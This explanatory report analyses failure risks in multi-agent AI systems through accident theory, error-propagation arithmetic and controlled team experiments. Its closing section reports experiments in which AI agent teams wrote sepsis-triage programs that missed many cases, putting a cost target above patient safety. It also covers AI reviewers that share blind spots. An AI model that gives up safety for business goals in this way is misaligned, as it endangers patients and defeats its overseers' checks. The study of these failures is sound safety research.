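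In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, common-mode error made security fall as guards were added. Shirking made this worse, while overcompensation had no such effect by itself. The simulation does not settle the disagreement, because it is built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses and so can show that they are coherent but not that real guards behave this way. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to collect data on forces of different sizes. A retailer can collect similar data much more cheaply by running its agents with and without the checker on orders that contain known mistakes.

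### Is the theory testable?

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers very few accidents, and that it is of little use for policy. Perrow's own examples support the point about coverage. He reviewed the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Chernobyl reactor accident, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and concluded that none was truly a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

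The vague definitions matter because they let an analyst grade a system after learning its accident record. Perrow admitted in his book that he might have done this himself, inferring from air traffic control's few accidents that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled and then looking for evidence. He wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme that came from studying the same systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes this admission and adds that Perrow graded entire industries, although two plants in one industry can have very different designs.

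Leveson and colleagues also find that the grid predicts accident rates badly. Nuclear weapons are in the dangerous cell, but none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Commercial aircraft are in the same cell and have a very low accident rate. Mining is low on the grid but has always been dangerous. Part of the problem is that the grid leaves out how much harm a system can do. A bakery can be as complex as a chemical plant without being able to poison a town. ASIFMA's comparison of tools with different stakes had the same flaw.

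Perrow's partial reply is that he predicts more system accidents, not more accidents of every kind, and that most mining accidents are ordinary component failures. But someone has to classify each accident after it happens, and hindsight can easily influence that judgment. A better reply is to measure the two variables independently of the accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that did so and supported his theory.

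An organisation that deploys agents can avoid the circularity more easily than Perrow could, because it can count the links and shared files, measure the hours between decisions, and record a grade before the system runs.

### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, electricity grids and firefighting teams. These groups worried constantly about failure, trained heavily, learned from near misses and deferred to whoever knew most about a problem. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. If these systems were complex and tightly coupled, as the researchers believed, Perrow was wrong to call accidents inevitable.

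Leveson and colleagues reply that the systems were much more loosely coupled than they looked. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers were at peace when the researchers visited, so they could postpone flights in bad weather. Perrow also describes air traffic control as a system that became safer when separation rules loosened its coupling. The low accident rate is therefore weak evidence against his theory, and it supports the advice to build in slack.

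The research also has a selection problem. Researchers began with organisations that had good records and looked for habits they shared. This cannot show that the habits produced the records, because organisations with bad records may have had the same habits.

Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal using both theories. According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability account inadequate. Yet Leveson and colleagues point out that a long list of near misses can mean either that the operators were lucky or that the defences worked well.

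Few organisations that run agents share the conditions of the original studies. La Porte and Consolini described people who knew almost everything technical about their work and used processes that had barely changed for years. A company that uses a language model knows much less about it, and the supplier may replace it within months.

The sailor's power to abort is still worth copying. It works because it can only move the system towards a state that is nearly always safe. The retailer could likewise let anyone pause orders, even without understanding the whole system. But stopping can also cause harm. Leveson and colleagues describe pilots at busy airports who broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off. A shop that paused all its orders for a fortnight would run out of food or nappies, so the retailer needs to decide in advance what counts as a safe pause.

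### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides wrongly assume that accidents begin with a failure. She distinguishes reliability, which means that a part meets its specification, from safety, which means that the system avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and turned off the engines.

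The detergent surplus is an accident of this kind. Perrow's definition fits it poorly because his system accidents begin with small failures, and none of the retailer's agents failed at its job.

Leveson's alternative is called STAMP, short for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, which is a limit that the system must never cross. Dulac and colleagues describe three main parts:

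- The constraints themselves, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft.
- A control structure, in which each level limits what the level below may do and receives information about what it did.
- Process models, which are what each controller, human or software, takes to be true of the thing it controls.

The retailer could set a constraint that stock on the shelves and on order never exceed eight weeks of full-price sales. Nothing enforces this limit in Design C. The ordering agent controls the orders, but it relies on a demand forecast that treats discounted sales as ordinary ones. In Design B, the supervisor has the information needed to enforce the limit but has not been instructed to do so. Analysts use STPA, a method built on STAMP, to look for gaps like these before a system runs.

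The controls can also decay. In Walkerton, Canada, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed a testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it did not have to report bacteria to the relevant ministries. Laboratories still tested the water, but the officials responsible for oversight had lost their source of information. The retailer would be in a similar position if, after an update, its software stopped recording which sales were discounted.

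Leveson and colleagues accuse Perrow of overlooking remedies other than redundancy, such as removing a hazard or separating the parts. This is somewhat unfair, at least to his encyclopedia entry, where he recommends simpler and more loosely coupled designs. Their main disagreement is about how much such changes can achieve. Perrow thinks some dangerous systems should be abandoned, while Leveson thinks engineers can usually reduce the risk if they accept some loss of efficiency.

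STAMP has a hindsight problem of its own. An investigator can name an unenforced constraint after almost any accident, but an assessor has to think of the constraint beforehand, which is difficult when the concern is interactions that nobody foresaw. Dulac and colleagues have a good answer to part of this problem. They point out that a ship needs lifeboats whether or not its designers can list every cause of sinking. Similarly, a limit on total stock would contain the detergent loop even if nobody at the retailer had noticed it. But the limit would not help with a kind of loss that nobody had considered.

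### Agents that vary and adapt

These theories came from systems whose machines behaved in fairly fixed ways. Engineers can put a valve on a test bench and measure how often it sticks. A language-model agent may answer the same request differently if the wording changes, and much of that wording comes from other agents. Its specification may be a page of ordinary English, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent met it, which blurs Leveson's distinction.

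Agents also adapt to each other. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) notes that they can adjust their behaviour through interaction without any change to the underlying model. Suppose the forecasting agent tends to guess high, and the ordering agent sees this in the shared memory and starts ordering a fifth less than the forecast. The shop does well at first. But if an engineer corrects the forecast and the ordering agent keeps subtracting a fifth, the shop runs out of stock because of the correction.

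Adaptation can prevent accidents too. Human operators are valuable partly because they can revise their understanding when their instructions no longer fit the situation. Perrow became less pessimistic about loosely connected systems after the year 2000 date change, when many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated. He suggested that dense webs with many alternative routes might recover in unplanned ways. A swarm whose agents can take over each other's work has some of that flexibility, but only if the agents do not all share the same fault.

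Campedelli argues that interacting agents may become "two-layered black boxes". One layer is the opacity inside each agent, and the other comes from the interactions between them. To find which agent started a problem, an investigator has to separate causes that run in both directions, which statistical methods do poorly when there is feedback. The argument is conceptual, and Campedelli does not measure how opaque any system is. It is still plausible, because in Hammond and colleagues' Q-learning example the interactions create opacity even though the individual agents are not opaque.

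The second layer may be thinner for software than for a reactor, however, because the retailer can keep every message, replay a bad week and change one agent at a time to see whether the surplus disappears. Investigators could not rerun the Three Mile Island accident this way. But the replay has to simulate the shoppers, so it is only as accurate as its model of them. The agents may also respond differently each time, so the retailer would need many runs to tell a real cause from chance.

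### What an assessor should look for

| Source | What to look for | In Design C |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Unplanned links, and too little time to respond to them | Discounts reach the forecast through shoppers, and nobody reviews the hourly decisions |
| Sagan | Safeguards that share a fault, or that make people less careful | A checking agent that uses the same model and reads the same forecast |
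| High-reliability research | People who report small problems and have the power to stop the system | Warehouse staff who notice the detergent but cannot pause an order |
| Leveson and colleagues | Limits that nobody enforces, and controllers with missing information | No cap on total stock, and no record of discounts in the forecast |
| Campedelli | Outcomes that nobody can trace to a cause | Logs that record each action but not what the agent had read beforehand |

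The retailer cannot use any of these checks to estimate how often a surplus will occur. Perrow reports that the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, where at least 4,000 people died. None became a comparable disaster, because the wind, the warning or the number of people nearby was different. The size of the detergent surplus likewise depends on details that differ from shop to shop.

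## Calculating how errors grow through chains, loops and shared faults

Simple arithmetic can still show which features of Design C would make its detergent surplus grow, and how sharply. Five small models cover chains of steps, connections between agents, feedback loops, cascades and shared faults. Their inputs are invented unless a source is named.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a job takes n steps and all of them have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happens at the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

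pⁿ

If each step in a ten-step job has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole job has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of success falls below half at the 69th step (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

The formula leaves out recovery. If later steps catch and repair four in five errors, a step that succeeds 95 per cent of the time becomes in effect 99 per cent reliable, and a chain of ten such steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. Without recovery, a chain of ten 95 per cent steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the steps always fail together, but only half the time if no two ever fail together.

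One error can also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding tool, running the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. Some of that drop may be due to task difficulty, since hard tasks produce more failed edits.

The same difficulty affects a well-known proposal about long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing is the same for each further minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord changed his mind in 2026 because success curves suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

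*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that those curves cannot settle the question. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. The average failure rate starts at 10.5 per cent. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the rate among the surviving tasks is about 3 per cent, although no task has become easier. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models and found that, when asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first steps, even though these were the same in the short and long versions. The retailer therefore can't measure p for a step in a short test and assume it will be the same in a long job.

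### Counting connections

The number of possible pairs among n agents is

n(n − 1)/2

Ten agents have 45 possible pairs and fifty have 1,225, so five times as many agents give about 27 times as many pairs. The number of possible loops grows much faster. Ten agents that can all message each other could form more than 1.1 million different loops, where a loop is a route that returns to its starting agent without passing through any other agent twice.

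These figures are upper limits because they count every pair of agents, as if each agent could affect every other. Ten agents in a sequence use only nine of the 45 pairs, as do a supervisor and nine specialists. Design B's four agents use three of their six possible pairs, and Design C's three agents use all three of theirs, so both designs have three direct links. The formula also leaves out the link that runs through shoppers, and it counts a weekly status message the same as an hourly price change.

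### Loops and their gain

If each trip round a loop multiplies a deviation by the gain g, then after t rounds

deviation = gᵗ × first deviation

The loop's gain is the product of the agents' reactions. Suppose the forecast in Design C is 100 units too high. The ordering agent buys 100 units too many, and the pricing agent responds with a discount that sells 80 extra units. The forecasting agent treats those sales as ordinary demand, so its next forecast is 80 units too high. The gain is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so after five rounds the error has shrunk to about 33 units.

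Suppose the forecasting agent also follows trends, raising its forecast by 1.5 units for every extra unit sold. The gain becomes 1 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and after five rounds the error is about 249 units. Only one agent has changed, and a forecaster that follows trends might well score better when tested alone.

A round here is a full delivery cycle. The model assumes that each reaction stays proportional, which stops being true once the warehouse fills up or the discount reaches its limit. It also ignores unsold stock from earlier rounds and assumes a single initial error. If the forecast instead added a new 100-unit error every round, the total error in a loop with a gain of 0.8 would level off at 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 units, so a gain below 1 keeps the total finite but not necessarily small.

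*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses an equation of this kind, with one gain for each pair of agents, to model false claims that agents repeat to each other. Real gains can be below 1. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured a factor of 0.644 for unsupported claims across chains of three agents, or about 0.8 per handover.

### The $23.7 million textbook

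In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the listings and worked out their pricing rules in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it.

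The gain of this loop was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268 a day, so prices doubled roughly every three days. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory noticed it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Ten daily rounds in that period would multiply the starting price by about 10.78, to $23.7 million, in line with the peak Eisen recorded on 18 April.

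The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. At the same gain, a price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to the peak, so the loop had probably run for weeks before Eisen's laboratory noticed it.

Neither rule looks dangerous alone. Profnath's multiplier was below 1, so its program pulled prices down, but it was so close to 1 that any mark-up above about 0.17 per cent by the other seller would have made prices rise. Two very simple programs were enough to cause the increase, and a price ceiling in either would have stopped it.

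### Corrections that arrive late

A loop designed to correct errors can also make them grow if its information is old. Let x be the amount by which stock exceeds its target, and suppose an agent removes a fraction k of that gap each round:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t)

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − k, so the gap shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. If k is above 1 the agent overshoots, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. Now suppose the agent works from the previous round's figure:

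x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1)

The gap now shrinks only if k is between 0 and 1. The table shows both cases for k = 1.2, rounded to whole units.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current figure | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous round's figure | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

In the second case, the agent corrects twice for the same 100 units because it can't yet see the result of its first correction. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings keep growing.

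Longer delays lower the limit further. With a delay of d rounds, k must stay below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), which is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round and about 0.62 with a delay of two. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* credits this result to Kuruklis and to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976).

This is why an agent's speed affects stability. If deliveries take three days, an ordering agent that acts once a day has a delay of three rounds and can safely correct up to 45 per cent of the gap each time. An agent that acts every hour has a delay of 72 rounds and can safely correct only about 2 per cent. A rule that corrects 30 per cent of the gap at every decision would therefore be stable in Design B and unstable in Design C, even though the shop, supplier and model are the same.

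The hourly agent could correct less each time, or it could count the stock already on its way. People often don't fully count that stock. In the Beer Game, a training exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from each other, players make this mistake, and small changes in customer demand become large swings at the factory. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) cites research in which language-model agents made the same mistake. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that such agents can also order differently from one run to the next even when demand and stock are the same.

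Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, looked for delayed swings in a 5G mobile network with simulated radio. One rule-based agent claimed capacity for a service that needed quick responses, while another cut total capacity when some of it seemed unused. Both agents acted every five seconds on information about seven seconds old. With both running, total capacity moved by an average of 8.4 units out of 51 after an initial settling period, but it did not move when the first agent ran alone.

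That comparison is weaker than it looks because the first agent cannot change total capacity and none of the four conditions tested the second agent alone. A coordinating program then cut the movement to 0.4 units. One of its rules blocked a second change to the same setting within eight seconds, which is longer than the delay, but accounted for only 11 of 548 rejected actions. The rest broke a limit on combined capacity, so the experiment supports a hard limit more clearly than it supports waiting between changes.

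### Cascades

For a cascade, suppose that each agent holding an error passes it to k others, each of which accepts it with probability p. (Both letters have new meanings here.) On average, one error produces R = kp more. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first error, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

With k = 3 and p = 0.2, R is 0.6 and the total averages 2.5 errors. If p rises to 0.4, R becomes 1.2 and the cascade can grow until there are no more agents to affect. Small changes in R matter most just below the threshold of R = 1, where the expected total doubles from 10 errors at R = 0.9 to 20 at R = 0.95.

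Even at R = 1.2, about 56 per cent of cascades die out early because the first few agents happen to reject the error. A single test run could easily miss the danger, and about one in twenty sets of five runs would miss it.

The formula also applies to agents that create other agents. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026), k is the number of new agents that each agent creates, and p is the chance that a new agent receives authority to act. If each agent creates ten helpers, and each helper has a 5 per cent chance of receiving authority, R is 0.5. On average, only two agents would then hold authority, including the first, regardless of how many helpers were exploring ideas without it.

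The model assumes that each message reaches a new agent and that agents never change their minds. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, relax both assumptions. In their model an error starts to spread if

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent accepts an error from a neighbour, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ measures how strongly the network's connections reinforce each other. When all n agents are connected, ρ is n − 1. For six such agents with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that fitted Xie and colleagues' decentralised teams, the left side is 1.85 and the error spreads easily.

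In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so this test predicts no growth even though an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. Loops let errors keep growing, but an error can reach every agent in a short chain without them if each agent trusts the output it receives.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Suppose the retailer has three AI reviewers check every order, and each misses 10 per cent of the faulty ones. If they miss orders independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, that cause alone gets 5 per cent of faulty orders past all three. If they miss exactly the same orders, the figure is 10 per cent. When c is the share of faulty orders missed through the common cause and m is each reviewer's miss rate on the rest, the general formula is

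c + (1 − c)m³

With c = 0.05, m is about 0.053, and the second term adds only about 0.01 percentage points. A hundred reviewers of this kind would still miss 5 per cent. This is the common-mode error that Sagan described in guard forces. Even if only 1 per cent of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, the joint miss rate roughly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

Measured overlaps between language models are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have predicted fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

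k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. However, the correct answers came from a majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

That explanation is less plausible for questions with set answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

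Voting may also be the wrong way to use reviewers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The retailer could instead let any one reviewer block an order, as the three-reviewer calculation assumes, but this would cause more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each objected to 10 per cent of good orders, together they would block about 27 per cent of them.

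### An extra agent can lower the risk

In the earlier cascade, each error reaches three agents, and each agent accepts it with probability 0.4. If the organisation adds a checker that stops half of all false messages, the acceptance rate falls to 0.2 and R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. A cascade that could have spread through the whole network now averages 2.5 errors.

A checker that shares the other agents' blind spot may stop half of all errors on average but none of the errors caused by that blind spot, so R for those errors is still 1.2. An ordinary program that compares total stock with a fixed limit can be a better checker than another language model because it shares few failure modes with the agents.

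An assessor learns less from the number of agents than from the gain of each loop, the delay before an agent sees its own results, how often agents accept each other's errors, and the weaknesses they share. Two programs were enough to cause the textbook spiral, while fifty agents that rarely accept each other's errors could keep most faults small. The number of agents still helps show how far a cascade could spread if nothing stopped it.

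### When agents adapt

These calculations treat p, k and g as fixed, but agents can change them by responding to each other. If the ordering agent learns to order a fifth less than the forecast, a gain of 1.2 falls to 0.96 and the surplus begins to shrink. If it instead learns that the supplier often delivers too little and starts ordering extra, the gain rises again. The retailer's measurement of the gain, even if correct when made, could therefore be out of date within months.

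An error can also grow for a while in a system that is stable in the long run, as *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) notes for predictive systems that retrain on data they have influenced. Suppose two agents each keep half of their own error from one round to the next, and the first also adds twice the second's previous error. If the second agent starts with an error of 100 and the first with none, the first agent's error rises to 200 and stays there for another round before it fades. If the error is measured in units of stock, a warehouse with room for only 150 extra units would overflow, even though the system would pass any test of long-run stability.

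Changing the direction of influence can make a stable system unstable. If the two agents alternate, with the first following the second in one round and the second following the first in the next, their errors more than quadruple every two rounds, even though errors would fade under either arrangement alone. An assessor who tested each arrangement separately would therefore miss this problem in a swarm, where agents decide as they go who follows whom.

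## Controlled experiments on teams of agents

The most direct way to test whether a team of agents is riskier than a single agent is to give both the same task. A fair comparison is difficult because a team usually uses more computation, and each member usually sees less of the task than a single agent would.

### The same budget, five structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to hold computing effort equal. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

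- In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results, much like the supervisor in Design B.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets its workers talk directly.

Each team had three workers. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how far above or below it the best and worst teams scored, as a percentage of that rate.

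| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
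| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, teams did about as well as single agents (a difference of −0.3 per cent), but the difference varied very widely between tasks.

The records of individual runs suggest why. In financial analysis, three agents could study a company's filings, regulatory news and operations at the same time, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the extra messages used up the budget without adding anything.

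A retailer has work of both kinds. Separate agents could probably forecast demand for garden furniture and for detergent without interfering with each other. But the price, forecast and order for one product depend on each other, so splitting those jobs among agents, as Designs B and C do, is harder to justify on this evidence.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the teams' total budget to the single agent's, but the settings they list suggest that the match was loose. A single agent could take ten steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 45 in total. If anything, this difference favours the teams, so it strengthens the evidence for their losses and weakens the evidence for their gain in financial analysis.

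### What a 17-fold error factor means

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are easy to misread because the paper defines error amplification in two ways.

The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails half its tasks and a team fails 60 per cent, the factor is 1.2. The paper reports a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates give 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03, or almost no amplification, for the other three structures.

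The figure of 17.2 is a trace-level factor. It estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced during a run. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, since the single agents already failed more than half of theirs. It is also hard to interpret as a measure of extra work. Independent teams have the highest factor, yet the paper counts no coordination failures in them because they don't coordinate. Once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency and the number of messages, the factor no longer predicted performance. An assessor should not use 17.2 to estimate a team's risk.

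Teams in which agents or an orchestrator checked the agents' work made on average 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 per cent more. Links between agents therefore helped, but too many of them caused coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these failures was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

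### More agents and newer models

Kim and colleagues varied team size for only two models, both from Google, in teams of up to nine agents. Both models did better with the first few extra agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams that build web applications, where the text processed per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This result concerns resource use, and a team that uses few resources could still be unsafe.

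Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the term that measures whether extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do well did not pass their strictest statistical test. The result that did pass shows only that such tasks have higher success rates overall. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it does not replace a direct comparison between a single agent and a team.

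Some results changed with three newer models, all from late 2025. On the web research benchmark, moving from a single agent to the best team raised the success rate from 45 to 48 per cent with GPT-5.2, from 36 to 50 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34 to 48 per cent with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Independent teams had been the worst choice on this benchmark with the older models, but they beat the single agent with both Gemini models. The formula that Kim and colleagues had fitted to the older models predicted that hybrid teams would be best with all three newer ones, but hybrid teams were not the best with any of them. An organisation that chose a structure for its agents by testing one model should therefore test again when it switches to another.

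### Reading the records of failed runs

Success rates don't explain why a team failed. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for reasons in execution records, which list the messages and actions in a run. They used grounded theory, a method from social science in which researchers build categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. This produced 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the distribution they found in more than 200 records from seven multi-agent frameworks, which are software kits for building teams:

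| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 21.30% | Nobody properly checks an output before the next agent uses it |

Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrate the last two groups. In one, agents that criticised each other's forecasts persuaded a correct minority to abandon its view. In the other, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability because later agents never checked whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

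Reading records by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model label them too. Its labels matched the experts' 94 per cent of the time, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). The collection then grew to 1,642 records, according to a figure caption reproduced in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), but the data file examined in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) held only 1,242.

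The study did not test single agents, so its percentages show how failures divide among types but not whether teams fail more than single agents. Several types in the largest group, such as losing track of a conversation or repeating a step, could also happen to an agent working alone. Only the middle group, a little over a third of the failures, is clearly about how agents interact.

The categories also suit teams inside one company better than agents that belong to different owners, because the frameworks had a common orchestrator and workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared the categories with failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63 per cent of the failures matched none of them. A retailer could use the 14 types as a checklist, but a clean result wouldn't prove that a system is safe.

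According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. Testing this conclusion requires running the same team structure with models of different ability, because counting failures cannot show whether better models would be enough.

### When safety is nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, used five Anthropic models to compare a team of agents with a single agent doing a whole programming job. In the team, a project-manager agent split the job among eight coder agents, which could not message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

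One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Even a program with no false alarms would then spend

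27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500

or $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

Teams running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs the same model wrote alone. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps, which supports Cemri and colleagues. Limited testing could also miss a large gap, since someone who tried Mythos Preview only on the recommender would have had almost no warning of its results on sepsis.

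Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the social shirking that Sagan described in guard forces. They had a language model read the records and mark whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. All three were less common in teams, where the coders mostly finished their own modules and stopped. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjustment for these three behaviours.

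This is good evidence of a cause but not proof, because the experimenters chose the team structure but only observed the behaviours. The explanation also fits the recommender much less well, because the same three behaviours accounted for about 16 per cent of the gap there, a share that was not statistically significant.

The attempted remedies are probably the most useful part of the study for an organisation. In the sepsis task they had these results:

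| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Coders, reviewers or the manager review each piece of work, with or without instructions to look for safety problems | No reliable improvement |
| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole program | No reliable improvement |
| Coders report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
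| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any file | Large improvement with some models, uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| A safety lead and a safety document together | The most reliable improvement across models |

Making one agent responsible often helped, but making every agent responsible did not do so reliably, as expected from the diagnosis. Mythos Preview teams with both a lead and a document caught about 25 points more cases than the ordinary single agent. Part of that advantage may come from the safety instructions themselves. Single agents also received a version of the task with two extra sentences about safety, and the best teams scored near the top of the range for single agents with and without those sentences. On the recommender, having both a lead and a document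 brought teams of most models to within a few points of the single agent, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

Lower safety scores in these experiments usually came with higher business scores, so the teams were making a different trade-off between safety and business results rather than simply being incompetent. All five models came from one company.

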